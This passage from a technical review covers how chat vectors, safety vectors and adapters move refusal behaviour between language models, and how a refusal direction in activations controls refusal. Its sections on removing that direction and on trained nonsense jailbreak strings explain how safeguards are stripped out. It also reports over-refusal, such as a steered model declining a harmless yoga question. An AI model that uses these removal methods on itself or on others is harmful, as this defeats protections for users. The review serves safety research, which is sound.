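Cao and colleagues used the same arithmetic to avoid repeating post-training, which a company normally has to do when it updates its base model. They added the difference between the Llama 3 base and instruct models to the newer Llama 3.1 base model, and called the method ParamΔ. The 70-billion-weight version reached about 95% of the official Llama 3.1 instruct model's average score. The table shows four of the twelve tests and the average of all twelve.

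| Test (70B models) | Llama 3 instruct | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3.1 base plus the Llama 3 difference | Llama 3.1 instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 81.5 | 66.2 | 83.9 | 87.7 |
| Grade-school math | 93.3 | 1.3 | 92.3 | 95.4 |
| Competition math | 50.0 | 16.2 | 49.8 | 66.2 |
| Using software tools | 85.2 | 13.3 | 82.9 | 90.0 |
| Average of all twelve | 76.2 | – | 75.9 | 80.1 |

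The transfer clearly worked, since the base model could barely do some of these tasks. But the 95% figure is less impressive because the old Llama 3 instruct model reached the same percentage unmodified. The new model has roughly the abilities of the one that supplied the update. In competition math, where Meta's newer post-training brought a large improvement, the new model stayed at the old level. If safety behaves the same way, a model that receives an old update would also miss later improvements in safety training.

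The method is more useful when the new base model has knowledge that the old one lacks. Cao and colleagues briefly trained the Llama 3.1 base models on the biography of a fictional scientist, then added the difference between the original Llama 3.1 instruct and base weights. The resulting models answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the biography correctly, while the official instruct models got none right. The new models did about as well as the official ones on most general tests, though the smaller one scored 11 points lower on one test of tool use.

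A simple formula predicts the scores fairly well: the new base model's score plus the points that post-training added to the old one's. On competition math, it gives 11.3 + (27.6 − 10.4) = 28.5 for the model with 8 billion weights, which scored 28.9. The formula explained over 99% of the variation across more than 500 measurements for each model size, but that figure is high partly because scores differ widely between easy and hard tests. Individual predictions can be far off. On instruction following, the formula gives 58.5 for the same model, which scored 72.3.

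The twelve tests cover knowledge, instruction following, code, math, science questions and tool use. None measures refusal, so the 95% figure measures only capability.

Capability scores also seem to be a poor guide to safety when an update is only partly applied. In the ParamΔ experiments, most scores changed little when the team scaled the weight difference by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. But half the chat vector was too weak to keep Chinese-LLaMA safe. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports a similar contrast in newer models. Moving the instruct versions of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B back toward their base models lowered their safety scores on a toxic-text test but barely changed their scores on a hazardous-knowledge test.

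### The geometry of the updates

Cao and colleagues also compared the directions of different post-training updates. They used cosine similarity, which for two updates u and v is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖, the norm, is the length of u. The result is 1 if the updates point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Updates from training on different data had similarities close to zero. This was true of the two updates that turned the Llama 3.1 8B base model into Meta's instruct model and into a DeepSeek reasoning model. But the updates behind the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 instruct models were notably similar, which the team attributes to shared training data.

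The similarity between Meta's two updates is the more informative finding, because unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular with this many weights. The cosine between two random vectors with n entries is typically about 1/√n in size, or roughly 0.00001 for 8 billion entries. The similarity may help explain why one update could replace the other.

The changes were larger in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, than in the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Cao and colleagues conclude that much of what a model learns in post-training is stored in the feed-forward layers. But in Llama models these layers have several times as many weights as the attention layers, so changing every weight by the same amount would produce a larger norm there. The size of a change is also weak evidence of which behavior it affects, since a small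 change in an attention layer could matter more for refusal than a large one elsewhere.

### Newer models and the missing refusal tests

Capabilities still transfer well in newer models. Lin and colleagues moved updates in both directions between the 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.0 and 3.1, though they did not test safety. The older update raised the newer base model's score for following instructions from 36.4 to 83.3, above the official instruct model's 80.5. The newer update raised the older base model's score from 34.5 to 76.6.

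*CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models after further pretraining on text about Hong Kong, some of it in Cantonese. On a set of tests of Cantonese and Hong Kong knowledge, the 8-billion-weight model scored about 3% higher than the official model that supplied its chat vector. The 30-billion-weight model scored about 3% lower, mainly because of an English test on which around 4% of its responses had trouble stopping.

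The vector again carried over the official model's language patterns. In a sample math problem, the smaller model reasoned in Simplified Chinese, as the official model does, although Hong Kong uses Traditional characters. The team needed reinforcement learning to make the models reason in Cantonese. They describe the vector as a source of alignment as well as instruction following, but after each training stage they tested knowledge, language, format and instruction following, not refusal.

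Yamaguchi and colleagues ran safety tests on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in seven languages, including Amharic, Bengali and Burmese. Models with a chat vector beat the original chat models on two tests of whether a model assigns higher probability to harmless sentences than to hateful ones. On a test of truthfulness, the Llama version scored 11 points lower than the original. The chat vector may not have caused the improvements on the hate speech tests, because chat models that the team only trained further in each language also improved on them. None of the three tests includes a harmful request.

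*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) gives more direct evidence on refusal, though from a narrower experiment. It merges two copies of a small Gemma 3 model, one fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests and the other to classify them. Refusal survived in every merged model, while the ability to classify was largely lost. A strong refusal update can therefore survive a merge, but both copies came from the same instruct model and neither update was a full post-training difference.

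Instruction following, conversation format and trained skills therefore transfer reliably between closely related models, often along with the original model's language habits. There is much less evidence that safety behavior transfers reliably. The Llama 2 experiments show that a chat vector can greatly reduce unsafe answers in a new language, at least according to an automated judge. It is plausible that refusal transfers as reliably as capability, because the full weight difference includes everything that safety training changed, but this is still an assumption. Testing it would require comparing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests before and after the transfer, in the language people will use.

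## Safety vectors and adapters: moving only the safety part

Training an instruct model on a new task tends to weaken its refusals. A developer who has done this usually wants to restore only the refusals, but a chat vector also carries skills, style and language habits. A safety vector is a weight update meant to carry only safety behavior. Researchers first built these updates by subtracting one model's weights from another's, and more recently by training small adapters.

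### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five instruct models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights on four harmless tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic. The average attack success rate on three sets of harmful requests rose from 32.2% to 39.9%, but the effect varied by model and task. Training on the news task raised the rate for Qwen2.5-1.5B from 41% to 60%, while GLM-4-9B's average rate barely changed and Llama-3-8B became slightly safer after training on yes/no questions.

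Other specialist training seems to damage safety more. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, report unsafe responses to 80% of test queries after fine-tuning on code, 47% after math and 8% after medical questions, against a safety threshold of 3%. Their setting includes models fine-tuned directly from a base model, so part of the gap may exist because some models never learned to refuse.

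Task training rewards only success at the task, and nothing in it holds the weights behind refusal in place. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, write the resulting update as a sum:

δ(task training) = τ(task) − τ(safety) + other changes

A repair should add back something close to τ(safety) without disturbing τ(task). A developer could prepare a safety vector once and reuse it after each fine-tune. The alternative, repeating safety training after every fine-tune, takes safety data and compute each time and can erode the skill that the fine-tuning taught.

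### Building and applying a safety vector

The most direct way to get a safety vector is to subtract a model without safety training from the same model with it:

δ(safety) = θ(safe) − θ(unsafe)

Developers rarely publish two models that differ only in safety training, and the full difference between a public base and instruct model is only a rough substitute. So researchers often train a copy of a safe model on harmful answers, which takes much less data than safety training, and use the resulting weight change with its sign flipped as the safety vector. They can also train an adapter directly to restore refusals.

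There are also several ways to apply the result:

- Addition is plain task arithmetic: θ(new) = θ(tuned) + λδ(safety).
- Interpolation takes a weighted average of the task update and a safety update, so more of one means less of the other.
- Projection uses the safety vector as a guide to which parts of the task update to keep.
- Low-rank filtering keeps only the main safety-related directions of the vector and adds those.

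A toy model with one weight for a task skill and one for refusal shows why filtering might help. The instruct model is at (0, 1), and fine-tuning on the task moves it to (1, 0.3). Training a separate copy of the instruct model on harmful answers moves that copy to (0.2, 0.3), so the reversed update is (−0.2, 0.7). Adding this to the fine-tuned model gives (0.8, 1). This fully restores refusal, but the model loses a fifth of its new skill because the harmful training also moved the first weight. Setting the first entry of the vector to zero before adding it would give (1, 1). Real weights aren't labeled by function, so it is hard to know what to remove.

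*Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) introduced RESTA, which simply adds a safety vector to the model's weights. *Safety Arithmetic* (Hazra and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a harmful direction from the weights and steers the model's activations toward safe responses. MergeAlign (Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) interpolates between the weight update for a field such as medicine and the update from general alignment training.

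Later teams used RESTA as a baseline and found that its side effects are often too large. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) applied it at the same strength to two fine-tuned models, one trained on harmful answers and one on summarizing conversations. Raising the strength increased the first model's share of safe answers from 10.5% to 74.4% but cut the second model's summary score from 50.4 to 6.3. Wu and colleagues found that RESTA reduced unsafe responses from 80% to 2% for their code model but raised them from 8% to 23% for their medical model.

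### Filtering the vector

LSSF, the method of Zhou and colleagues, starts from the same kind of vector as RESTA, a reversed harmful update, and filters it before adding it. For each weight matrix W, the method works as follows:

1. Run the safe model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and record the outputs Z = WX, where X holds the inputs to the matrix.
2. Find the directions in which these outputs vary most, using singular value decomposition. It gives each direction a strength σ.
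3. Keep the r strongest directions as the columns of a matrix U, and form P = UUᵀ. Multiplying by P keeps whatever lies along those directions and discards the rest.
4. Add the filtered vector: θ(new) = θ(tuned) + αPδ(safety).

The number of directions kept, r, differs from matrix to matrix. The method computes each direction's share of the total, pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ², and adds directions until their entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, exceeds a set fraction of the entropy over all directions. A matrix whose outputs spread over many directions therefore keeps more of them. The method also gives the strongest directions somewhat more weight.

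The table shows results for models fine-tuned to sort questions by topic. Their training data included some harmful examples, so they rarely refused before the repair.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: refusals | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 63% | 4% | 68% | 20% |
| RESTA | 25% | 33% | 63% | 94% |
| LSSF | 64% | 100% | 68% | 100% |

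RESTA worked tolerably on Qwen and badly on Llama, while LSSF restored refusals on both without reducing accuracy. After full fine-tuning on medical questions, RESTA lowered a score for how closely Llama's answers matched the reference answers from 0.53 to 0.27, but LSSF lowered it only to 0.50.

A further experiment tested whether the filter preserves general abilities. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on jailbreak data to make it more robust cut its instruction-following score from 82 to 35 and its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 68 to 20. Adding only the filtered part of that update to the original model raised refusals on one test from 87% to 98% and left both scores unchanged. Much of the damage from a safety update may therefore be avoidable, but this doesn't show that safety occupies a fully separate part of the weights. A single automated judge scored the refusals, and the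 main experiments used models with 7 and 8 billion weights.

### Training a patch on damaged models

TRACE, the method of Li and colleagues, changes how the safety vector is made rather than how it is added. It is intended for companies that fine-tune their models on customers' data and offer the result through an API. These companies cannot predict what data a customer will use or how long the training will run, so a vector tuned for one amount of safety damage may be too weak or too strong for another.

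TRACE therefore simulates the damage while it trains the repair. It alternates between two steps:

1. Update a copy of the instruct model on a mixture of harmful examples and ordinary tasks, as a customer's training might.
2. Freeze that copy and train a low-rank adapter on top of it, so that the two together refuse harmful requests and still do the ordinary tasks.

The copy becomes less safe with each round, and the adapter has to work on all these versions in turn. The company then adds the finished adapter to every customer's model without adjusting its strength. The next table shows the share of safe answers from models that customers trained only on harmful examples, using three datasets of increasing size.

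| Repair | Llama-3.1-8B: small | Medium | Large | Qwen3.5-9B: small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 10% | 11% | 3% | 5% | 2% |
| RESTA | 99% | 15% | 8% | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Best of six other methods | 100% | 67% | 23% | 44% | 53% | 38% |
| TRACE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the data mixed harmful examples with a real task, at least 94% of answers were still safe with TRACE, and task scores changed by no more than 1.7 points. SafeDelta, a projection method, was just as safe in that setting but cut Llama's score on math problems from 40% to 2%. Training the customer's model up to six times as long barely affected TRACE, and its lowest rate of safe answers was 98.7%.

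The team also replaced the reversed harmful update in RESTA's addition formula with the TRACE adapter. In the earlier test with two customers, this raised the share of safe answers at RESTA's safest setting from 74.4% to 97.8% and the summary score from 6.3 to 46.3. Most of RESTA's trouble therefore seems to come from its vector rather than from addition.

A perfect safety score does not rule out excessive refusal. The tests covered blatantly harmful requests, summaries, database queries and math, so a model that had started to refuse harmless questions about, say, poisons or weapons would score just as well. Li and colleagues leave such borderline cases, and attacks designed against the adapter, to future work. They used one automated judge for each model. The protection also assumes that customers never receive the weights, so it does not carry over to open-weight models.

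### Translating each adapter separately

Many people now download a finished adapter instead of fine-tuning a model themselves. They don't have the adapter's training data, and they usually have no safety data either. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeWTral, a method for this case that repairs an adapter using only its weights.

The experiments used seven base models of 7 to 72 billion weights, so that whether the combined model refused would depend largely on the adapter. The models answered about 70% of harmful requests with adapters for specialist fields such as medicine, law and chemistry, and 1.4% with adapters trained on the same material plus safety data.

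These pairs of adapters served as the training data. A neural network received the weights of the unsafe adapter and learned to predict those of its safe partner. The team trained two such translators for each base model. The cautious one made small changes that preserved expertise but left more harmful answers on average, while the aggressive one moved adapters much further and erased a good deal of what they knew. A third network, the router, looks at simple statistics of each weight matrix and sets a number g between 0 and 1 that blends the two:

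W(repaired) = (1 − g) W(cautious) + g W(aggressive)

The blend cut the average attack success rate from about 70% to 13%, according to three automated judges. It lowered accuracy on specialist questions by 3.7 points on average, compared with 23 points for the aggressive translator alone and 2.8 for the adapters trained with safety data from the start. The results were weakest on the two largest models, where attacks still succeeded 21% and 23% of the time. Leaving a whole field out of the translators' training raised the attack success rate by at most 7 points.

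The method was much less effective on adapters from outside the laboratory. Across 14 adapters downloaded from a public site, the share of clearly harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Individual results ranged from a 47-point drop to a 6-point rise. Two automated jailbreak methods still succeeded on 28% to 38% of attempts against repaired adapters from the team's own collection.

Two older methods, SPLoRA and CSU-LoRA, use the weight difference between base and instruct models to judge which parts of an adapter are safe. Instruct models with specialist adapters answered 54% of harmful requests before the repair. SPLoRA reduced this to 47% and CSU-LoRA to 44%, which are relative reductions of 14% and 19%. NeWTral achieved an 85% reduction from its own, higher starting rate. The whole post-training difference therefore seems to be an imprecise guide to which parts of an adapter are safe.

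### Whether one correction fits every task

Arazzi and colleagues attribute the weakness of the older methods to the fact that adapters for different fields need corrections in different directions. For eight fields, they calculated the correction by subtracting each unsafe Qwen2.5-7B adapter from its safe version. Corrections for different fields had an average cosine similarity of only 0.028, compared with 0.207 between an unsafe adapter and its own safe version. They conclude that no fixed direction can make an arbitrary adapter safe.

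The measurement does not fully support that conclusion. Low similarity between corrections from separate training runs shows that quite different weight changes can restore refusal, but it does not rule out a single change that works in every field. TRACE used one adapter for all its customers with good results. The team's own analysis also found that a repaired adapter moved the activations for harmful requests along a single direction associated with refusal, so different weight changes may well have much the same effect on the activations.

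SafeGene trains one adapter per model to make a slightly damaged copy behave like the safe original. It drops the adapter layers that react least specifically to harmful requests and adds the rest to each fine-tuned model, using a few safety examples to set a strength for each remaining layer. In the five models that Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned on harmless tasks, this lowered the average attack success rate from 39.9% to 28.4%, below the 32.2% of the original instruct models, with no loss of task accuracy on average. Adjusting the strengths contributed little, since the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-7B was only 1 to 1.6 points higher with all strengths fixed at 1.

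| Method | Model size (billions of weights) | Harmful requests answered, before and after | Cost to the task | Automated judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSSF | 7 and 8, with checks at 3 and 14 | 96% to about 0% (Llama, topic sorting) | 0 to 3 points | One |
| TRACE | 8 and 9 | 82–98% to about 0% (harmful data only) | At most 1.7 points | One per model |
| NeWTral | 7 to 72 | 70% to 13% | 3.7 points on average | Three |
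| SafeGene | 1.5 to 9 | 40% to 28% | None on average | One, plus a second for one model |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the models had been damaged in different ways. Only NeWTral tested models with more than 14 billion parameters or used several judges throughout. In SafeGene, both judges' figures improved after the repair, but they differ widely on how unsafe the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B were beforehand. By the main judge's count, these models answered 43% of harmful requests before the repair and 32% after it. A second judge, on a sample from the same tests, counted 80 harmful answers out of 2,400 (3.3%) before the repair and 11 (0.5%) after it.

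Each team also ran competing methods itself, and the results conflict. SaLoRA, which builds a fixed safety component into adapter training, reduced attack success from 47% to 37% in Wang and colleagues' tests but had no effect in Arazzi and colleagues' tests.

### Constitutional adapters

All these repairs use harmful requests at some point in their construction. Lowet and Kurzeja first trained on refused and successful jailbreaks, but the results generalized poorly to unfamiliar attacks. In *Constitutional adapters*, they instead trained on text about good conduct that contains no harmful requests or jailbreaks.

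The team had Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, write about 18,000 documents based on Anthropic's published constitution for its models. Roughly nine in ten are stories about an AI character, and the rest are conversations between an assistant and a user seeking advice on a dilemma. The same process produced a control corpus of nearly the same size, about 45 million tokens, from an invented handbook on careful work. The handbook has chapters such as "Mistakes and spoiled work" but no ethics. The team matched the two corpora in length and format and limited stock phrases that were common in only one of them.

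Next, they trained one adapter on each corpus, both from the same random starting point, and subtracted one from the other:

ΔW = B(constitution)A(constitution) − B(control)A(control)

Subtracting one adapter from the other should cancel what they share, here the style and format of the synthetic documents, as in contrastive weight steering. Each adapter has rank 4, so the difference has rank 8. For the 4-billion-weight model in the main experiments, the difference contains 426,000 numbers, about 0.01% of the model's size.

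The team trained both adapters on the base model Qwen3.5-4B and added the difference to the instruct model without further training:

θ(new) = θ(instruct) + αΔW = θ(base) + Δ + αΔW

This is the reverse of a chat vector transfer, because an update learned before post-training still works after it. Training the adapters directly on the instruct model protected better against multi-turn attacks but often reduced capability more, so it had no consistent advantage.

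The table shows attack success rates, averaged over three training runs for the adapters. In the adaptive attacks, another language model revises a single request until it works. In the multi-turn attacks, the attacking model leads a conversation toward the harmful goal. Refusal steering is activation steering based on the refusal direction, which the next section explains.

| Defense added to Qwen3.5-4B | Four fixed jailbreaks | Adaptive single-turn attack | First multi-turn attack | Second multi-turn attack |
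|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 44% | 99% | 95% |
| Written safety instructions | 13% | 26% | 96% | 90% |
| Refusal steering | 11% | 4% | 91% | 88% |
| Control adapter | 48% | 99% | 98% | 89% |
| Constitution adapter | 3% | 19% | 89% | 77% |
| Difference of the two | 4% | 3% | 75% | 59% |

The difference adapter improved defense against multi-turn attacks by about 30 percentage points on average, roughly four times as much as refusal steering, but most of these attacks still succeeded. The subtraction helped only against adaptive and multi-turn attacks. The constitution adapter alone did just as well against fixed jailbreaks.

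The control adapter shows that harmless training can weaken safety. It was trained on text about gardening, repairs and similar matters, yet it raised the success rate of the adaptive attack from 44% to 99%. Both adapters probably disturb the model in a similar way, so that subtracting the control adapter removes much of the disturbance. It is less likely that the control adapter simply learned the opposite of refusal and that subtracting it adds refusal back, because applying it in reverse, by itself, also weakened the model's defenses.

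The adapters also remained effective in long contexts, unlike written safety instructions. The team inserted up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses between the instructions and a jailbreak. With enough text in between, the model with safety instructions did worse than the model without any.

The difference adapter has considerable side effects. Over-refusal rose by 10 to 18 points, about the same as with refusal steering. On XSTest, the model refused 5% of safe prompts without a defense and between 12% and 40% with the adapter, depending on the training run. Its score on a programming test fell from 46% to about 25%, and its score for using software tools fell from 78% to 64%. Its knowledge score fell by only about 4 points and its math score by about 2. An operator can lower α to reduce these side effects, but this weakens the protection. Another option is to raise α only for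 suspicious conversations.

Results varied widely between training runs, which adds uncertainty: for the first multi-turn attack, the gain ranged from 16 to 34 points. A single automated judge scored the jailbreaks, with manual checks of a sample. Lowet and Kurzeja designed the method for operators who keep control of the model and did not test attacks by people with access to the weights.

### Transfer between different architectures

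Plain subtraction needs two models with the same layout, so it cannot move safety from, say, a Llama model to a Qwen model. Two methods meant to work more broadly have the same restriction.

ENCHTABLE works on models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, and Wu and colleagues call it compatible with diverse architectures. However, for every model it repairs, it needs a safely trained model of the same architecture and the pretrained model that the repaired model was fine-tuned from. It changes how the vector is computed by training the safety update on a first-order approximation of the model, which should keep safety more separate from other tasks. It then adjusts the strength of the update before merging to limit interference with the task. This reduced unsafe responses from 80% to 5% for the code model and from 47% to 4% for the math model. For the medical model, the paper's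 text gives 0.2%, but its summary table gives 23.3%, which is the same as RESTA's figure and probably a copying error.

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *CNT*, copy individual weights from a donor model instead of adding a vector. The donor must have the same architecture as the recipient but can come from a different training process. If m is a list with a 1 for every weight to copy and a 0 for every other weight, the new model is

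θ(new) = (1 − m) ⊙ θ(recipient) + m ⊙ θ(donor)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The same formula can also take the form

θ(new) = θ(recipient) + m ⊙ [θ(donor) − θ(recipient)]

so the method still relies on a weight difference, but applies it only at selected positions. It selects them by estimating how much each differing weight contributes to the gap in behavior between the two models. Typically it copies between 0.012% and 0.24% of the weights. In the experiments that added a function to a model, accuracy on the intended behavior rose by 40.84% on average, with almost no change in general knowledge.

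Copying weights between separately trained models should normally fail, because their neurons are in different orders. To deal with this, Zhao and colleagues first test how much random copying disturbs the recipient, then choose a donor that disturbs it little. They used seven models, the largest with 15.7 billion weights. Three of the seven belong to the Llama 3 8B lineage, so shared ancestry may explain part of the success.

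In these studies, the training recipe, not the weights, carries over from one architecture to another. Arazzi and colleagues had to train new translators for every base model. Lowet and Kurzeja reused their two corpora to train separate adapters for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, with one training run for each. These adapters also generally helped, but their effects were somewhat smaller and more variable than in Qwen.

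## The refusal direction: how instruct models represent refusal

Many instruct models have a refusal direction, a direction in their activations that affects whether they refuse. Researchers find it by comparing a model's activations for harmful and harmless requests, so they need only the instruct model and not the weight difference. NeWTral's repaired adapters moved the activations for harmful requests along such a direction.

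### Activations and the residual stream

While a model processes text, it keeps a vector of numbers for each token. At the start, this vector represents only the token itself. Each layer then reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result:

x(after the layer) = x + attention output + feed-forward output

This running total is called the residual stream. Layers add to it instead of replacing it, so later layers can still use what an early layer added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. The vector has 1,536 entries in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 5,120 in Qwen2.5 14B.

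A vector with 5,120 entries is a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, so moving the point in one of these directions makes later layers process the text as more "French" or "angry".

### The difference of means

The usual way to find the refusal direction is to subtract two averages:

r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

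Averaging cancels much of what varies from one request to the next, such as wording, but it keeps every systematic difference between the two groups, including those unrelated to refusal. If the harmful requests mention weapons more often than the harmless ones, r will partly represent weapons.

To remove the direction from an activation x, researchers first shorten r to length 1, which gives r̂ = r/‖r‖. They then subtract the part of x that lies along it:

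x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂

This is called projecting out the direction. Suppose activations have only two entries and we have two harmful and two harmless requests. The activations average (4, 5) for the harmful requests and (1, 1) for the harmless ones, so r = (3, 4), which has length 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

| Request | Activation | Amount along r̂ | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, first | (4, 6) | 7.2 | (−0.32, 0.24) |
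| Harmful, second | (4, 4) | 5.6 | (0.64, −0.48) |
| Harmless, first | (0, 2) | 1.6 | (−0.96, 0.72) |
| Harmless, second | (2, 0) | 1.2 | (1.28, −0.96) |

Before the projection, the amount along r̂ clearly separates the two groups. Afterward it is zero for every request, and both groups have the same average, (0.16, −0.12). The requests still differ in the one remaining direction. In a real model, thousands of other directions remain, so removing one can leave most abilities intact.

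### What the direction controls

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues applied this method to 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Projecting out one direction, found separately for each model, largely ended these refusals. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests too. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful."

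Permanently editing the weights has the same effect as removing the direction while the model runs. The table shows test scores before and after removal for the largest model in each family.

| Model | General knowledge | Grade-school math | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
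| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

Scores on knowledge and math tests barely changed, but truthfulness scores fell in every model. Arditi and colleagues point out that the truthfulness test includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

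The refusal direction also seems to matter when nobody intervenes on the activations. Some jailbreaks append a string of apparent nonsense to a harmful request. In Qwen 1.8B, one such string reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random strings of the same length left it high. The parts of the model that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the added string. This was one string in one small model, but it suggests that the jailbreak worked by suppressing activation along the refusal direction.

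Written safety instructions can preserve some refusals after the refusal direction is removed. In a second test, the edited Llama 2 7B answered 23% of harmful requests with its standard instructions and 80% without them. The difference was similar in the larger Llama 2 models, but the Qwen models' standard instructions, which say little about safety, gave almost no protection. Further analysis suggested that the wording of the instructions did not fully explain this contrast, and that the two model families may respond differently to instructions in general.

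The refusal direction is named for its effect, and it may not represent refusal itself. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple name.

### What base and instruct models share

Du and colleagues tested whether post-training creates such directions or inherits them from the base model. They first computed a truthfulness direction in both the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B by subtracting the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones. The two directions were very similar. On each of six datasets, a classifier built from the base model's direction recognized true statements in the instruct model to within 4 points of one built from the instruct model's own direction. Adding the base model's direction switched the instruct model's answers between "true" and "false" as effectively as adding the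 instruct model's own.

By contrast, the refusal directions of the two versions had a very low cosine similarity. The next table shows how often three instruct models refused harmful requests after the team removed either each model's own refusal direction or that of its base model.

| Instruct model | No change | Own direction removed | Base model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 1% | 95% |
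| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% |

In the two larger models, removing the base model's direction had little effect on refusals. Adding it also did little to make the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma refused 75% of them with its own direction added and 9% with the base model's. The small Qwen model is a partial exception, since removing the base model's direction ended most of its refusals.

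The refusal direction transfers better from chat models to base models than the reverse. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues used the refusal direction from chat models to both cause and suppress refusals in base models. They concluded that, in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, post-training strengthens a mechanism that already exists. Du and colleagues studied the same two models and concluded that post-training changes the refusal direction.

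These conclusions may be compatible. If adding the instruct model's direction makes a base model refuse, the base model's later layers can already turn that signal into a refusal. Post-training might then mainly train the earlier layers to produce the signal reliably for harmful requests. The base model often answers such requests, so its difference of means would mostly reflect other things, such as topic.

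The Llama results fit this explanation. Removing the base model's direction from the base model itself reduced its refusals only from 21% to 17%, so the measurement probably missed much of what causes them. Du and colleagues also had to use different prompt formats for the base and instruct versions of Llama, which may explain part of the difference between the two directions.

Separate post-training efforts can produce overlapping refusal directions. Removing the direction found in another group's fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B from Meta's instruct model reduced refusals from 98% to 36%. The two models share a base model but were post-trained on different data. This is further evidence that post-training builds on something in the base model, even if it does not show up in the base model's own refusal direction.

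### How many directions there are

Removing one direction does not always end refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports a replication in which refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%. In the fine-tuned Llama model just mentioned, removing its own refusal direction reduced refusals only from 99% to 79%. The method may have found a poor direction in these cases, or refusal may depend on several directions.

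Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, argue that refusal depends on several directions. They trained each direction so that adding it would cause refusal, and removing it would stop refusal without changing the responses to harmless requests. Removing a trained direction lowered truthfulness scores about 40% less, on average, than removing the direction computed as a difference of mean activations. Part of the damage that Arditi and colleagues saw therefore came from removing other things their direction represented, not from the loss of refusal.

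The team then searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal, which they call concept cones. A cone with N dimensions contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

where b₁ to b_N are perpendicular vectors of length 1. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), for example, the cone contains every arrow that points up, right or anywhere between. If this were a refusal cone, (0.6, 0.8) would control refusal, but (0.6, −0.8) might not.

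They tested models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and found cones with up to five dimensions in all of them. As they added dimensions, more of the directions inside the cone had only a weak effect. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported cones with more dimensions, possibly because their longer activation vectors leave more room for separate directions.

A cone with several dimensions could still reflect a single mechanism, because perpendicular directions can affect each other. Suppose a layer adds to direction B only when the activation along direction A is large. Removing A then weakens B in later layers, even though the two are perpendicular. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of influence between refusal directions, so they introduced a stricter condition called representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one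 doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction at any layer.

Several refusal directions approximately met this condition, though each new one had less effect than the last. Removing them together from Gemma 2 2B suppressed refusal more than removing any one of them and, with enough of them removed, more than removing the difference of means. Combining differences of means from different layers gave no similar improvement. These results are the best evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism.

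However, manipulating a direction can control refusal even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. To check this, the team trained nonsense strings that suppressed one of the independent directions. Of the requests containing these strings, 36% succeeded as jailbreaks, about as many as when the team removed the direction itself. But the training also selected for strings that made the model comply, so the successes may have been partly due to other causes. The team also trained all the directions on the same example responses, produced using the difference-of-means direction, so the directions may be less distinct than they seem.

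### Different reasons for refusing

Models also decline harmless requests, for example when a question lacks necessary information or asks about personal experiences that a model cannot have. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, measured a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, crime, professional advice, incomplete questions and mistaken refusals of harmless requests. They used three instruct models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights each.

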